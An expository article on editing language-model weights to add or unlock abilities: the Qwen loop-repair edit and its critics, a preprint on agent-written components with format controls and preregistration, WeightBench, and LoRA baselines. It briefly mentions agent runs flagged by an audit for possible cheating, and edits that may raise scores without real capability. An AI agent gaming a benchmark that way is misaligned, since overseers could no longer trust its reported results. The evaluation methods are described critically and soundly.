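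The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The edited model also did better on GSM8K, a set of word problems (from 13.8% to 67.1%), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (from 21.0% to 62.3%). Fewer loops could help on all three tests, but better mathematics would be unlikely to triple the IFEval score.

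According to IT之家, the MIT researchers concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but cannot necessarily create one it lacks. When they tried the same method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. This result fits their conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because Gemma is about a third of the size of the Qwen model and may have had less ability to uncover.

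The critics therefore object more to how the result was presented than to what the researchers concluded. Goworek and colleagues agree that the gain comes from stopping the loops. Citing a critique by Curtis Pyke, they add that the gain "shrinks sharply" under other sampling settings. Such settings might make the choice of each token more random, or penalise tokens that have already appeared. If a different setting breaks the loops, the original model can reach some of the same answers with its weights unchanged. The MIT researchers used the same settings before and after the edit, so the comparison is fair for those settings, but the original model does very badly under them. Goworek and colleagues give no figures for other settings, so it is unclear how much of the 40-point gain would remain.

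### Finished answers and correct answers

A score on a test like MATH-500 can be split into two factors:

score = share of answers finished and readable × accuracy among those answers

Suppose a model finishes 16% of its answers and gets half of those right. It scores 16% × 50% = 8%. If an edit raises the share of finished answers to 95% and half of those are still right, the score rises to 47.5%. The whole gain then appears to come from finishing more answers.

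The two accuracies of 50% refer to different sets of problems, though, and the ones the model finished at first may have been easier. Of every 100 problems, it originally finished 16 and solved 8. Suppose that without the loops it would have solved only a quarter of the 79 additional problems it finishes after the edit. It would then have scored about 28%, so the edited model's score of 47.5% would mean that it had also got better at solving the problems. Selection can also make a harmless edit look harmful, because accuracy on the finished problems can fall when harder ones join the set, even if the model does no worse on any single problem.

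To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to break the original model's loops by some other means and collect its answers to the same problems. She could penalise repeated tokens, or interrupt the model shortly before the limit and ask for a final answer.

The published figures for the Qwen edit do not even fit the simple product. If 93% of the original model's answers reached the limit, it finished only 7%, yet the grader marked 7.9% as correct. The grader must have accepted some answers that the model had stated before the limit cut it off. The formula therefore needs another term:

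score = F·a + (1 − F)·b

Let F be the share of answers finished, a the accuracy among finished answers and b the accuracy among unfinished ones. For the original model, F is 7% and the score is 7.9%, so a is nearly 100% if b is 1%, but only 46% if b is 5%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these figures about how accurate the original model was when it finished an answer. For the edited model, F is 66.9%, and a is between 68% and 71% if b is within the range possible for the original model. Accuracy among finished answers may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so these figures don't show that the edited model is better at mathematics.

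### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers had already argued over the same question about ordinary training. In one common method, a model writes answers to problems, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points, but random rewards still raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues found that the model already reasoned in program code in 65% of its answers, and that training raised this to over 90%. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families, so the effect depends on what a model already tends to do.

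*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of being solved within 100 attempts. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when k was 1, but fewer when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

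Two papers from 2025 disputed this. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues) reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues objected that an original model given many attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better than the originals.

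Repeated attempts can test the claim that a model lacks an ability, but only if the model is very unlikely to guess the right answer. With three answer options, at least one of five random guesses will be right 87% of the time. Guessing a 40-digit product almost never succeeds, so even one correct answer in a thousand attempts would be evidence of the ability.

### A criterion for absence

Reasoning steps can make an even larger difference. Willison (2026), a software developer, had Qwen3.8 27B add two numbers of 1 to 13 digits and write the answer in words. With reasoning switched off, it got 23.57% of 5,070 sums right, and almost none when both numbers were long. With reasoning on, it got 167 of 169 right. The second run had only one sum for each combination of lengths, but the gap is too large to be explained by the smaller sample. Someone who tested only direct answers would have concluded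 that the model could not add long numbers.

Rivadeneira Quintero therefore fixed a criterion for absence before the official sessions in which the agent wrote components for puzzles and multiplication. The puzzle tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems. In the tracking puzzles, for instance, people repeatedly swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what. For each task, he tested the original model in five ways:

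- direct answers to 250 public puzzles
- direct answers to sealed puzzles from his own generator, usually 500
- chain of thought with the collection's three worked examples
- the same with a looser rule for when the model must stop
- the same with the algorithm explained in the prompt

To pass a test, the model must score more than five percentage points above the score for guessing. He calls a task "absent" if the model passes none of the five tests, "compile" if it passes only with chain of thought, and "improve" if it passes with direct answers. All the scores below are percentages.

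| Model and task | Threshold | Direct, public | Direct, sealed | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, looser stop | Reasoning, algorithm given | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracking 3 objects | 38.3 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 38.0 | absent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracking 5 objects | 25.0 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 | absent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracking 7 objects | 19.3 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | absent |
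| Qwen2.5-1.5B, liar puzzles | 55.0 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 | compile |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, navigation | 55.0 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 76.0 | improve |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, true-or-false expressions | 55.0 | 83.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 87.2 | improve |
| Gemma 3 1B, tracking 3 objects | 38.3 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 48.4 | compile |
| Gemma 3 1B, tracking 5 objects | 25.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 | absent |
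| Gemma 3 1B, tracking 7 objects | 19.3 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 17.6 | absent |
| Gemma 3 1B, liar puzzles | 55.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 | compile |
| Gemma 3 1B, navigation | 55.0 | 47.2 | 57.8 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 74.4 | improve |
| Gemma 3 1B, true-or-false expressions | 55.0 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 | improve |

This criterion is stricter than the one the early weight edits had to meet. Rivadeneira Quintero describes a follow-up to the MIT post in which edits taught a Qwen model facts and an invented operator. The model could already use these when they were written in its prompt, so the edits replaced a few lines of text. The last column gives scores with the algorithm written in the prompt, to check whether text would be enough here too. But that prompt was the best of the reasoning prompts in only half of the rows, and for Gemma on three objects it scored nine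 points lower than the standard examples. Testing one prompt is therefore not a substitute for testing all five, and an untested sixth might have scored higher than any of them.

### Near misses and length limits

For three objects, Qwen's best score was 38.0%, or 95 of 250 puzzles. One more correct answer would have put the score above the threshold and changed the class to "compile". Rivadeneira Quintero gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.2% to 44.2%, which includes both the 33.3% expected from guessing and scores well above the threshold. A model whose true accuracy was 40% would miss the threshold on 250 puzzles about 28% of the time. A model that only guessed would pass any one test about 5% of the time, and would be more likely than that to pass at least one of the five.

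The result for five objects is much clearer, since every score is below the 20% expected from guessing. With seven objects, the best score was three puzzles short of the threshold. Rivadeneira Quintero's wording, fixed in advance, is that the model "cannot track shuffled objects", followed by the qualification that it was within 5 points of chance. The qualification is accurate, but the data don't support "cannot" for three objects. That one puzzle affects only the label. The size of the gain is not in doubt, since the five official Qwen components average 99.1% on new three-object puzzles.

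Both models' classifications for navigation depend on which set of puzzles is used. Qwen passes with direct answers on the public set but scores 50.0% on the sealed set, while Gemma passes only on the sealed set. Either model would have been classified as "compile" if it had been tested only on the set it failed.

Long multiplication raises the same problem as the Qwen mathematics edit. With chain of thought, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 0.3% right on the 12 lengths where the capability counts as absent, but 59% of its chain-of-thought answers across all lengths reached the 2,048-token limit. If that share also holds for those 12 lengths, the model's accuracy on the problems it finished was at most about 0.7%. This is better evidence of inability than the pilot on 20-digit addition, where the limit cut off almost every attempt. At 15 digits, the model still solved 15% of the sums.

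The limit may still be too low for the longest products. Schoolbook multiplication of two 20-digit numbers needs 20 partial products of about 21 digits each and 19 running totals that grow to 40 digits. Qwen writes one token per digit, so these lines alone take about 1,000 tokens, not counting carries, labels or corrections. If the model also wrote out each of the 400 single-digit products, as in "7 × 8 = 56", it would exceed the limit. The limit for the edited Qwen3.5 model was 16 times higher.

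The model also always chose its most probable next token on these prompts. The Qwen3.5 result depends so much on settings like this that it would make sense to repeat the multiplication test with a longer limit and several randomly sampled attempts per problem.

The class also depends on the cut-off. Gemma scored 3.7% on its absent lengths, so multiplication counted as a "compile" task for that model, but a threshold of chance plus five points would have classed the task as absent. In the addition experiments, the cut-off was a direct score of 2%. The label covers only the lengths tested. Qwen correctly answers 11.0% of a public set of large multiplication problems without any reasoning, so it does have some ability to multiply.

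### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one

The reinforcement learning results suggest that a list of elicitation methods should also include light training, but training on solved examples can teach the ability it was supposed to reveal. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA for each task, using as many examples as the agent could have run through the model. After training on tracking puzzles, Qwen got 100.0% on new three-object puzzles of the same design. If this training counted as elicitation, we would have to say that Qwen already had the ability before training.

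He also tested the LoRAs on reworded puzzles, with new scenes, names and sentence structures. The results for Qwen, in percent, fall into a pattern:

| Task | Guessing | Original model, direct | LoRA, familiar wording | LoRA, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 50.0 | 83.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Navigation | 50.0 | 57.2 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| Liar puzzles | 50.0 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 55.8 |
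| Tracking 3 objects | 33.3 | 31.6 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 20.0 | 17.6 | 86.4 | 35.0 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 14.3 | 13.6 | 80.9 | 28.5 |

The gain survived rewording on tasks where the original model could already answer directly, and largely disappeared on tasks where it could not. Gemma shows much the same pattern. One reading is that training strengthened an existing skill at evaluating expressions but, on the liar and tracking puzzles, taught the model something tied to their wording. The original model could solve most of the liar puzzles by reasoning step by step, but training apparently did not turn that skill into an equally flexible ability to answer directly.

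The comparison is rough, because an expression has less wording to change than a story about people swapping objects. Failure on new wording also doesn't show whether an ability is new. An early written component for tracking was exact on its own puzzles but scored 31%, 30% and 25% on reworded ones with three, five and seven objects, compared with 36.7%, 18.7% and 15.0% for the original model. That component certainly added a new computation, since the agent had just written it, but the computation was narrow.

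What the training examples could have taught is a useful clue. Random rewards could teach no mathematics, so a gain from them must come from something already in the model. The answers to thousands of tracking puzzles, however, could teach a model tracking. To elicit an ability without teaching it, researchers could train the model to finish and state an answer on problems it already solves, then test it on ones it fails. The multiplication LoRA came fairly close to this. It was trained on numbers of up to six digits and learned the required format, but got only 1.3% right on lengths absent from training. This is some evidence that Qwen has no hidden ability to give long products directly, though it might still be able to work them out step by step.

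### Asking an agent whether an ability is missing

An agent that edits weights needs to know whether a model lacks an ability or has it but is blocked from using it, because the two cases require different work. Weakening one direction may be enough to stop a model from looping, but it won't give a model the ability to multiply 20-digit numbers. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether agents can judge this from the weights. In five of its 42 tasks, the agent receives a mix of edit requests, some difficult but solvable and others impossible within the allowed budget, and must refuse the impossible ones.

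Three Claude models averaged between 0.491 and 0.500 on these tasks, which Marasini and colleagues describe as essentially random guessing. The scores hardly varied, with none below 0.485 on any task. If half the requests are impossible, a model that gave the same verdict every time would score about 0.5. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260 and a DeepSeek model scored 0.181. But the benchmark gives zero to any run that ends without a valid submission or that its automatic audit flags for possible cheating. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. Scores below 0.5 may therefore reflect these zeros rather than worse judgement.

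*WeightBench* counts an edit as impossible if it would need knowledge the original model never had. This assumes that edits are small, so the written components, which add thousands of neurons, don't contradict it. A correct refusal in the benchmark therefore shows only that the edit is impossible within a limit on edit size. Rivadeneira Quintero cites the benchmark as his reason for testing whether a capability is absent by running the model instead of asking the agent.

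In four other tasks in the benchmark, an agent must repair reasoning loops, much as in the Qwen edit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models tested scored zero on all four. Marasini and colleagues did not run GPT-6.1-sol on these tasks or report any results for Astra. They also restricted how much an agent could run the model it was editing. The results suggest that such repairs are hard for most agents under those restrictions, but they do not show whether Astra's repair worked.

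The restrictions matter because an agent that can run a model many times may find a good edit by trial and error. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit which improves a benchmark "may have been found by search rather than by understanding". Astra had up to 50 rounds of feedback on Qwen. Goworek and colleagues report that Matthew Honnibal, another critic of the MIT post, points out that all of the post's experiments on language models gave Astra access to Python as well.

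Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools, and asked what each had learned. One network sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of animals and vehicles. Claude named the dataset and gave real evidence, since the output weights do separate the vehicle classes from the animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to output positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped these four together but named them as the animals that normally occupy those positions. Even when he shuffled the values within each weight matrix, which destroyed the network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. He concludes that Claude combined correct local calculations with what it remembered about familiar datasets.

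Ahmed acknowledges that a different model's readings of different networks are weak evidence about Astra and Qwen. How an agent found an edit also doesn't determine what the edit changed, because trial and error can produce a real repair, and an agent that understands a network well may still change only how the network presents its answers. Researchers can test Astra's account of the loops separately from the score. If the direction in layers 15 and 19 causes the loops, restoring it in the edited model should bring them back, and strengthening it while the original model is answering normally should start one.

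## Measuring the gain against the original model

A modified model can score differently from the original for reasons unrelated to the new component. Adding a component often means saving the model in a new file, running it with different code and storing its numbers at a different precision, and any of these can change some answers. To measure what the component adds, a researcher needs a version of the original model that shares these changes but lacks the component. Rivadeneira Quintero used such a control in the final test of his components.

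### Three versions of the same model

For this test, he combined components in each model, one per task. Qwen2.5-1.5B has five, for tracking, liar puzzles, navigation, true-or-false expressions and multiplication. Gemma 3 1B has four, because none of its multiplication components worked alongside the tracking ones. He scored both combined models on BIG-Bench Hard using a public leaderboard's rules, which rescale the accuracy on each of 24 subtasks so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, then take the average.

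Output format (the layout and length of an answer, and whether the model states one at all) matters little under these rules, because the model doesn't write an answer. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so a model can't lose points by repeating itself until it reaches a length limit.

File format and numerical precision can still affect the comparison. File format covers how a file stores the weights and which code loads and runs them. The released Qwen model runs in bfloat16, while the modified one uses 32-bit numbers. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can hold only multiples of 1/16, so two options with scores of 10.01 and 10.02 would both round to 10 and tie.

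The format control is the original model in the new file format and at the new precision, without any component:

| | Released model | Format control | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New components | no | no | yes |
| File and precision | original, bfloat16 | new, 32-bit | new, 32-bit |
| Score, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.95 | 19.75 | 41.05 |
| Score, Gemma 3 1B | 10.25 | 10.28 | 32.86 |

For Qwen, the gain over the released model is 41.05 − 19.95 = 21.10 points. This is the change someone switching models would see, and it includes any effect of the file and precision. The gain over the format control is 41.05 − 19.75 = 21.30 points, which excludes those effects and leaves only the effect of the components. For Gemma, the gain is 22.61 points over the released model and 22.58 over the format control. Rivadeneira Quintero counts the smaller gain in each case, 21.10 for Qwen and 22.58 for Gemma,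 so he can't benefit from picking the weaker baseline.

The choice of baseline hardly affects these gains, but it greatly affects the measured side effects. On Wikipedia text, the most probable token differs between the format control and the released model at 237 of every 10,000 positions for Qwen and 174 for Gemma. The limit he set for a component was 1 in 10,000, so a component that did nothing would fail if he compared the modified model with the released one.

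In a smaller example from the addition experiments, the released Qwen model got 58.2% on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a model with an addition component got 58.1%. The format control also got 58.1%, so the component did not cause the one-question difference.

This kind of control works only if removing the component restores the original model. One liar-puzzle component changed one of the original model's matrices, so setting the component's output to zero did not reproduce the format control. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore did not measure the component's effect on other benchmarks.

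### The ceiling on the score

The components cover six of the 24 subtasks, which limits how far they can raise the average. In the published baseline for Qwen, the rescaled scores are 0 on all three tracking subtasks (results worse than guessing count as 0), 5.6 on liar puzzles, 14.4 on navigation and 67.2 on true-or-false expressions. Raising all six scores to 100 would add 512.8 points in total, which would raise the average over 24 subtasks by 21.37 points. The same calculation for Gemma gives a maximum gain of 22.52.

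Both combined models essentially reach the ceiling. Gemma's gain of 22.58 is slightly above it because Rivadeneira Quintero calculated the ceiling from a baseline measured with different software. Multiplication adds nothing to this score because it is not one of the 24 subtasks.

The combined Qwen model also scores above Qwen2.5-7B, which has nearly five times as many parameters and scored between 34.89 and 35.01 in three measurements. But 25 of the combined model's points come from six perfect subtasks (6/24 × 100 = 25). The other 18 subtasks contribute 16.05 points, the same as in the format control. A program that solved the six subtasks and guessed on the rest would score 25, more than the original Qwen model. The comparison with the 7B model is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, and Rivadeneira Quintero makes no claim about that.

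He also tested whether exact addition would help on GSM-HARD, an ordinary benchmark of word problems with large numbers. Giving the original Qwen model a perfect external calculator for sums and differences raised its score from 23.5% to 28.25%, which is less than his target of a five-point gain. An addition component would do worse still because it responds to only one form of prompt.

### Side effects

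Rivadeneira Quintero measured the KL divergence between each modified model and its format control on 1,023,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It was exactly zero for both combined models, as expected if every gate stayed closed.

He also ran the rest of the leaderboard. Both combined models gave the same answers as their format controls on all 15,845 items from five other tests, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science, multi-step reasoning and general knowledge. On the 4,261 items from the other 18 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, each combined model got the same questions right as its control. The evaluator did not record which option a model chose on these subtasks, so two different wrong answers would count as the same result.

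The individual components did less well. Four of the 45 that the agent finished for puzzles and multiplication broke the rule on side effects. That rule limits the mean KL to 0.01 and changes in the most probable token to 1 in 10,000. It also requires that no other test score drop by more than one point or by a statistically significant amount.

Two of the four were navigation components, which changed the most probable token at 2.6 and 44 of every 10,000 positions. Their mean KL was at most 0.00042, far below the limit, because an average over all positions can hide large changes at a few of them. The other two were multiplication components for Gemma. One had a KL of zero on WikiText but lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 2.2 points, possibly because IFEval prompts have the chat layout that the component's gates detect and Wikipedia articles do not.

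None of the four went into a combined model. Rivadeneira Quintero chose each component by its accuracy on hidden validation problems, then by its KL on WikiText, then by how few runs the agent had needed. The combined models' clean results therefore come from selected components, and a typical session is somewhat more likely to produce a component with side effects.

A KL of zero on a sample doesn't rule out rare misfires, even in the kind of text the sample covers. The addition experiments drew the same number of positions from 1,000 passages. If a component misfired in 3 of every 1,000 Wikipedia passages, a sample of 1,000 passages would contain no misfire about 5% of the time.

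A more important gap is the lack of tests on text that resembles the trigger. Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that prompts close to a task prompt can open a component's gates and change the answer. For example, someone might use the exact wording of a multiplication prompt but ask for the product in Roman numerals. Unrelated articles don't test this case. A tester would have to write prompts that share parts of the trigger but ask for something else, and compare the modified model with the format control on them.

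### Sealing, amendments and failed sessions

Before the first official session, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test items, the rules for success and many of the sentences that would report the results. Fixing the rules in advance, called preregistration, prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable threshold after seeing the scores. He then computed a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain, which shows when the record was made. Anyone who later receives the files can use the hash to check that they haven't changed, but not whether anyone looked at them in the meantime.

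The scores on the hidden validation problems are biased upward, because the agent could stop once they were high. The sealed test contains different items, and a fixed evaluator ran it once for each component.

He made about thirty dated amendments to the plan, most of them about hardware, missing results or wording. He accidentally saw part of the test results three times. The first time, he saw how one Qwen tracking component did on 50 test puzzles before he wrote the rule for choosing components for the combined models. That rule selected the same component from four that were tied on validation accuracy and KL.

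This could have biased the choice, but the effect on the headline score must be small, because the five Qwen tracking components average between 99.3% and 99.7% on the public puzzles. Even if one of them caused every error, using it instead of the chosen one would have lowered the combined model's score by less than half a point.

Ten earlier tracking sessions counted as official until a component from one of them did badly on reworded puzzles. Rivadeneira Quintero then reclassified them as development sessions, revised the agent's manual and ran ten new sessions. He did this before the final test and never ran the old components on that test. The results therefore show what the agent can do with a manual revised after an earlier failure.

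Five of the 50 official sessions for puzzles and multiplication reached a 12-hour limit without producing a component, and they count as zero under the rules for success. The rule for tracking requires at least three of five sessions to reach 90% on every tracking task that the original model could not do. In Gemma, exactly three sessions did and the other two produced no component. With one more failure, Gemma would not have met the rule. Gemma's tracking components average 99.8% with three objects over the finished sessions, but 59.9% if the two failed sessions count as zero.

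The study is a preprint by a single author. When it appeared on 24 November 2026, the code, test items and session records were not public, and Rivadeneira Quintero said he would release them after peer-reviewed publication. An outside check is more valuable because Claude Code wrote the components and also helped write the evaluator and the baselines. Two replications from the same month, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) and one by Goworek and colleagues, repeat experiments from the earlier MIT post and do not test these components.

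### Training and solvers as baselines

Besides the original model, a component needs comparison with other ways of adding the same ability. Rivadeneira Quintero's main comparison is with his LoRAs, which had the same budget of model runs as the agent. These are the results for Gemma on new items with the familiar wording, in percent:

| Task | Components, finished sessions | Components, failed sessions as zero | LoRA |
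|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 99.8 | 59.9 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 99.8 | 59.9 | 24.8 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 99.2 | 59.5 | 15.6 |
| Liar puzzles | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Navigation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| True-or-false expressions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Multiplication, lengths the original lacks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.1 |

LoRA matches the components on the easier puzzles but does far worse on tracking more objects and on products longer than those in its training data. In Qwen, LoRA scores higher than the components on navigation and true-or-false expressions if failed sessions count as zero. One session failed on navigation and two on true-or-false expressions, which lowers the components' scores to 80% and 60%.

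The LoRAs also change the model's predictions on unrelated text. Their mean KL from the format control is 0.13 nats per token in Qwen and 1.18 in Gemma. In Gemma, this means token probabilities typically change by a factor of about three. The difference is partly due to the LoRAs' lack of gates. Loading a LoRA only for prompts of the right kind would avoid most of the damage.

The budget is equal only in the number of times each method could run the model. The agent also worked for several hours per session and had its manual and its knowledge of the algorithms, while the LoRA was trained only on solved examples. The results therefore don't show that writing weights is better than training when both start from the same information.

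*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on more equal terms. It uses a small transformer that turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions and whose training data included "jump" only by itself. A language model received the grammar of the commands and wrote a program that changed 257 of the transformer's weights. Accuracy on longer commands containing "jump" rose from 0% to 99.8%. Training the transformer on examples generated from the same grammar did about as well, reaching 99.6%, but it changed 152,718 weights, and some of the examples were also in the test.

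Prompting is another alternative. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses six tasks to compare weight edits with prompting and with gradient training. The outputs of the edited models and the fine-tuned models were equally close to those of a model with worked examples in its prompt.

Rivadeneira Quintero planned three more baselines but did not run them in the final test: an exact solver running as an ordinary program, a parser written for the fixed wording of the puzzles, and the original model reasoning step by step. The missing solver results matter because a component could hardly be more accurate than a solver. His own exact solver agreed with the answer key on all 250 public puzzles in every subtask, and he cites a system by Justin Donaldson that gets 100% on tracking and liar puzzles with a parser and solver outside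 the model. The component's possible advantage is that the model needs no outside program, but the accuracy scores don't measure how useful that is.

### Controls for edits to existing weights

The edits in the MIT post change weights that the model already uses, so there is no separate component to switch off. A format control would remove any effect of the file and precision, but not the edit's effects that are unrelated to mathematics. Kundu shows that those effects can be large. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 Astra's task of improving Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics, and Claude's edits raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%.

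All of these edits act at the model's output. They change the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and they scale down the signal from which the model computes the scores of all tokens. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Kundu therefore tested the scaling without the other changes. Scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the full gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval.

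Changing a setting in the program that runs the model would alone have produced a third of the gain. The remaining changes mostly affect when the model stops reasoning, so the rest of the gain probably doesn't come from new mathematical ability. Astra edited internal layers instead, so these proportions may not hold for its edit.

Li and colleagues use a different control, which tests whether an edit depends on the particular network. In their method, a language model writes a program that reads a network's weights, measures its activations and computes an edit. One program raised a small image classifier's accuracy on noisy images by 32.7 percentage points. It finds neurons that do little on clean images and turns them into gates that open on noisy images and subtract the shift that noise causes in the activations.

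They then tried to transfer the improvement to five classifiers with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. They either copied the edit, adding the same numbers to the same weights, or reran the program, which measured the new network on 64 labelled noisy images and computed a new edit. Across ten programs, reruns kept 83% to 110% of the original gain on average, while copied edits changed accuracy by between −1.42 and +0.01 points.

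Copying fails because independently trained networks arrange their computations differently. On one network, for example, the rerun put its gates in layers 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 6. Before copying, matching neurons that behaved alike hardly helped with noise, and recovered only about 4 points for a program that handles low-contrast images. Copies worked on networks that started from the same pretrained weights, where they kept 96% and 87% of the gain from a rerun.

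The successful reruns are evidence that a program does not rely on a lucky fit to one network, but not that programs transfer better than training does. When Li and colleagues reused the best training recipe on the new networks, it kept 89% and 98% of its original gain, although that gain was smaller to begin with.

They also tested how much of the improvement depends on reading the network. They gave the same language model the architecture, the example images and feedback on its attempts, but not the network's weights or outputs. The resulting programs still gained 10.8 points on noise and 11.2 on low contrast, after allowing for any loss on clean images, compared with 31.8 and 18.0 for programs written with full access. These figures are rough because each condition had only one session, but they suggest that general knowledge about image classifiers accounts for about a third of the gain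 on noise and over half on low contrast.

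## When a compiled component gives right answers without the intended mechanism

A gain over the format control shows that a component causes the right answers, but not that it carries out the algorithm in its description, because a test covers only the kinds of input that its designer thought to include. A component can pass by running a shortened algorithm, by relying on the exact wording of the prompt, or by working as a separate program that the host never uses. A model trained to imitate a program can also pass without running the program.

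### Carries that cross too many columns

All ten of Rivadeneira Quintero's official addition components got all 3,000 random test sums right, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. However, they can fail when 5 to 8 columns in a row each sum to nine.

For example, in 444444445 + 555555555, the units sum to 10 and generate a carry. Each of the other eight columns sums to 9 and passes the carry on, so the answer is 1,000,000,000. If a component applies the carry formula to only the five columns to the right of the digit it is writing, the six rightmost digits still come out correctly as 0, because the carry starts at most five columns away. For each of the next three digits, the five columns all sum to 9, so the formula gives no carry and the digit stays at 9. The leading 1 is missing for the same reason, and the answer is 999,000,000. With eight columns instead of five, only the leading 1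 is missing, and the answer is nine zeros.

Random sums seldom reveal this. For a five-column window to fail, five adjacent columns must each sum to 9, and the column to their right must generate a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more, so the probability at any one place is 0.1⁵ × 0.45, or 4.5 in a million. A sum of n digits has n − 5 such places. Over the lengths from 6 to 30 digits this makes 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 places, or 32,500 with 100 sums per length. The expected number of failures in the whole test is therefore

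32,500 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.15

(This allows leading zeros, which hardly changes the result.) A component with a five-column window would get a perfect score about 86% of the time. For an eight-column window, the expected number of failures is about 0.0001. A tester would need about 61,000 random sums with the same mix of lengths to have a 95% chance of catching the five-column limit, and about 79 million for the eight-column limit.

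A test built from the specification needs far fewer sums. Column addition has to work wherever a carry starts and however many nines lie to its left. A 30-digit sum has 465 combinations of starting column and number of nines. Testing each combination once with a carry starting there and once without takes 930 sums. The longest sums the agent could run had 12 digits. Those need only 156 tests, which would have fitted into one of its 50 runs.

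Quirke and colleagues constructed sums like these for training because their early models failed on long carries. They changed randomly chosen digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. Such sums and other rare cases made up 60% of the training data.

Trained networks can have the same fault. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* failed on long carries because its three attention heads cover only the column being written and the two to its right. This is equivalent to stopping the carry formula after two terms. The paper predicted this weakness from its analysis of the model and confirmed it with experiments.

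The tester also has to choose the right hard cases. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when trained models extrapolated to 20-digit sums, almost all their failures involved at least three carries, with at least two in adjacent columns. More carries than that made no further difference. But adjacent carries don't have to form a chain. In 77 + 77, each column generates its own carry, so a component with a very short window still gets the sum right. A test that only counted carries would mix such sums with the ones that matter here, where one carry causes the next.

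Whether the limit counts against a component depends on the claim about what it does. The claim that it "adds numbers, following carries through at most five columns" may be exactly right, but the claim that it "adds numbers of up to 30 digits" is inaccurate, even after 3,000 correct answers.

### The same puzzle in other words

Rivadeneira Quintero's early tracking component was exact on puzzles that varied the names, objects and single words but kept the same sentence pattern. On reworded puzzles, it scored only 31%, 30% and 25%. If its gates had stayed closed on the new sentence patterns, it would have matched the original model's 36.7%, 18.7% and 15.0%, so the component was probably active but misread some of the sentences.

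For the second round of tracking sessions, the agent had a revised manual that described the low scores and warned that sentence patterns would change, but gave no examples from the hidden puzzles. Of the 35 puzzle components in the final test, 29 were perfect on every reworded task, and the lowest score on any task was 76.8%. So the agent could make a component handle more varied wording once it knew that this was necessary. The results don't cover unannounced kinds of rewording, and Rivadeneira Quintero does not claim that the components understand free natural language.

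LoRA did much worse on new wording in Gemma, as it had in Qwen (scores in percent):

| Task | Guessing | LoRA, familiar wording | LoRA, new wording | Components, new wording | Combined model, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 33.3 | 100.0 | 40.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 20.0 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
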